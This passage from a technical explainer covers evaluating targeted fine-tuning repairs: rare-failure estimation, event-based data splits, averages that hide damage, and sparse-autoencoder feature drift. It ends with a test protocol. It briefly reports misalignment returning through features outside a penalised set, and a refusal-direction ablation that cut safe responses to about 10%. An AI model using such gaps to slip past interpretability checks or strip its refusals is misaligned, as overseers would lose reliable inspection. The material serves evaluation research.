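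Importance sampling, an older approach that doesn't assume a straight line, weights each failure in the amplified batch by how likely the target model is to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable estimates with a tenth of the samples that direct counting needs. But if the amplified model rarely produces some kinds of failure, the estimate can fall far below the true rate, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. In one of the ALE comparisons, none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs appeared in the amplified batch, and importance sampling gave an estimate that was 1.3% of the true rate.

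ALE would not make it easier to find failures that a gated repair misses. Where the gate stays closed, the base and repaired models give the same probabilities, so there is no difference to amplify. A better choice for those failures would be the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which needs only one model. The method repeatedly moves its sampling effort to the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

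### Splitting the data by event

A repair like TaCT uses rare cases for four purposes, and each needs its own set. The table divides 100 invented storms among them.

| Purpose | Storms | What reusing another set's storms would do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding features | 30 | Favour features that fit quirks of those storms |
| Training the adapter | 35 | Hide memorising if the same storms also served as the test |
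| Setting thresholds and other choices | 15 | Set thresholds too high if these storms also served to find the features |
| Final test | 20 | Make the reported error too low |

A feature ranks near the top partly because it happened to be strong on the storms used to find it. It will usually be weaker on new storms, so the threshold will be too high and the gate will miss some of them.

Choosing settings by their error on the test storms can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their measured errors vary by 1.5 Pa between runs, as TaCT's do. The lowest of the ten errors will be about 2.3 Pa below their average by chance, which is as large as TaCT's lead over an ungated adapter.

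Maps of the same storm should all be in either the training set or the test set. If the model trains on one map, testing it on another from six hours later measures little more than memory. Splitting by season is safer still, because storms active in the same week share much of their surroundings. For a language model, the examples to keep together are those that share a template or source document, or that paraphrase each other.

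Related cases also reduce the effective size of the test. With *n* cases in groups of *m*, and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same group, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. TaCT's test had about 456 cases. With 20 per storm and ρ = 0.8, that is worth about 28. If none of the 456 forecasts had failed badly, treating them as independent would bound the failure rate at 0.7%, while counting 23 storms would bound it at 12%.

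Cross-validation is a sound way to reuse the few available storms. It repeats the whole procedure, including the search for features, leaving out a different group of storms each time. This measures how well the procedure works on average, so the final repaired model still needs its own test.

### Averages that hide damage

Suppose a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 ordinary questions correctly. After a repair, it corrects 200 of its errors but makes 200 new ones, so its accuracy is still 90%. All 200 new errors are in one group of 400 questions, such as those about drug doses.

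| Questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses (400) | 380 (95%) | 180 (45%) |
| Everything else (9,600) | 8,620 (90%) | 8,820 (92%) |
| All (10,000) | 9,000 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) calculates the change in accuracy as 100(G − L)/N, where G is the number of correct answers gained, L the number lost and N the total number of answers. Here G and L cancel, so accuracy does not change. Dividing L by the number of answers that were correct before the repair gives the share of those answers that the repair made wrong, which is 2.2% overall and at least 53% for drug doses.

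A model may get a question wrong after fine-tuning only because its earlier correct answer was a lucky guess. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how often this happens on multiple-choice tests. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both before and after training, about 10% of answers are lucky guesses, and 30% of those would be wrong the next time. So about 3% of all questions would go from right to wrong without any forgetting.

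Averaging over training runs can hide damage too. If one run loses 6 points in translation and another loses 6 points in arithmetic, the average loss is 3 points in each. But each run produced a model that is 6 points worse at something, and users get the model from only one run. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* therefore finds the worst loss in each run before averaging.

The groups need to be chosen carefully, because broad tests can miss the damage. *CapTrack* (2026) examined models fine-tuned for law and medicine and found that the largest losses were in robustness and default behaviour, which tests of general knowledge don't measure. For a gated weather model, the groups to check include ordinary patches where the gate opens, patches next to an open gate, and storms outside the tropics that resemble typhoons. If the ordinary patches where the gate opens make up 1% of the map and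 their error rises by 10%, the global error rises by only 0.1%.

### Looking inside the repaired model

Output tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning might show damage that these tests miss, and three recent studies give an idea of how well this works.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on four tasks: logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at every layer checked, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. But when both sets of activations were passed through an SAE trained on the original model, the similarity between the resulting feature strengths was as low as 0.557.

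A small change in the model can cause a drop like this. For the activation (2.0, 1.0, 0.9), the five-feature SAE from the worked example gives features 1, 2 and 3 its highest scores, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and keeps features 1 and 2. If fine-tuning moves the activation to (1.9, 1.0, 1.0), those scores become 1.94, 0.92 and 1.0, and the SAE keeps features 1 and 3. The two activations have a similarity of 0.998, but their feature strengths have a similarity of only 0.80. Chopra's SAE uses a threshold for each feature instead of keeping the top few, but this can have the same effect. Comparing fine-tuning with a random change of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from such near-ties.

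Chopra also looked at which features switched on or off when he moved the original activations in the main directions of the change. Many were unrelated to the task. At layer 22, features about computer code made up 5 of the 20 he examined for mathematics and 4 of the 10 for logical inference. These samples are small, and he doesn't say how common code features are in the SAE as a whole.

He also concludes that safety training mostly disrupts early layers, because 30 features switched at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But he examined the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts differ because layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one.

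A larger study, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), trained SAEs on six base language models and applied them to the chat models that developers had fine-tuned from those base models. Reconstruction was only about 7–9% worse, so the old features could still describe the new activations. On the 13–17% of tokens where the two versions' activations differed most, each version had 100 active features, of which about 18 to 67 were shared (a Jaccard overlap of 0.1 to 0.5). Some of the turnover may again come from near-ties, since Huang and colleagues found that rare features often drop out after a paraphrase.

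Their test of refusal is stronger evidence that features had taken on new roles. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 features most specific to harmful requests. Only 5 features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. So a list of features found before fine-tuning may not describe how the model works afterwards, even when the SAE still reconstructs its activations well.

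How much adaptation changes a model's features probably depends on the method and the data. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adapted through its prompts. Feature strengths changed only slightly, and existing features explained most of the gains. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* reports a worse result with LoRA, where an SAE trained on the original CLIP became unreliable as the images differed more from ImageNet's everyday photographs. Its reconstructions were less accurate, and its features were less specific to particular classes. Retraining the SAE on the adapted model recovered much of the loss.

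### One SAE as guide and inspector

An SAE that guided a repair is a poor choice for inspecting it, because if the SAE has no feature for some pattern, both the search and the inspection will miss that pattern. Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed a related risk in their misaligned models, where misalignment returned through features outside the set they had penalised.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE captures what a repair changed. If a repair changes an activation by 5% of its length in a direction the SAE can't represent, missing the change entirely adds only 0.25% of the activation's squared length to the reconstruction loss. Prasanth K trained new SAEs on the changes that LoRA made to Gemma-2-9B, and over 93% of their features aligned only weakly with those of the ready-made SAE. This is consistent with the *Feature Drift* results, because old features can describe the whole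 activation well even if they describe the small change badly.

Retraining the SAE on the repaired model helps, but the new features may not match the old ones. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed language models through several rounds of training on their own output. Updating the SAE restored most of its reconstruction accuracy. Classifiers using all of its features worked as well as before, but those using only the top few did not. A gate uses only a few features, so one would have to choose the features and thresholds again after each update.

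TaCT avoids part of this problem. Its gate takes its input from the frozen layers before the adapter, so for any given map, the features can't drift and the thresholds stay valid.

This protection weakens once the repaired model's own output becomes its input, as in the later steps of a long forecast or the later tokens of a language model's answer. Inputs can also change for outside reasons, such as a warmer climate. Keeping the gate closed whenever the SAE's reconstruction error is unusually high could help, but SAEs represent rare patterns worst, so this might close the gate in the strongest storms.

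The layers after the adapter have no such protection. One could inspect them by training a second SAE on the repaired model, or classifiers on its raw activations, and then check whether any apparent damage also shows up in the outputs.

### A test protocol

The main result should be a table of errors in four groups, with the base model's error alongside.

| Cases | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
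| Failure cases | The error should fall | The error should barely change; the number of cases shows how much the gate misses |
| Ordinary cases | Any rise is direct damage | Any change has spread from open patches, and if every gate is closed there should be none |

The steps are:

1. Before training, define what counts as a failure and how much worse ordinary cases may get. Run the frozen model on the test inputs to see where the gate opens.
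2. After training, fill in the table for each region, season and stage of storm. For forecasts, do this at the full lead time as well as after one step, and record whether the gate opens on more patches as the forecast goes on.
3. Train an identical adapter with a gate on random features that opens as often as the real gate, both inside storms and elsewhere. It is also worth trying an SAE with random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly frozen SAEs explained only 6% less of the activations' variance than fully trained ones, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the learned features are meaningful.
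4. Train an ungated adapter of equal size on the same data for the same number of steps, and put the same effort into choosing its settings.
5. Repeat every version with several random seeds, and retrain the SAE for at least some of them. If runs vary by 1.5 Pa, a difference of 1.5 Pa between two methods takes about eight seeds of each to detect. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole storms as well.
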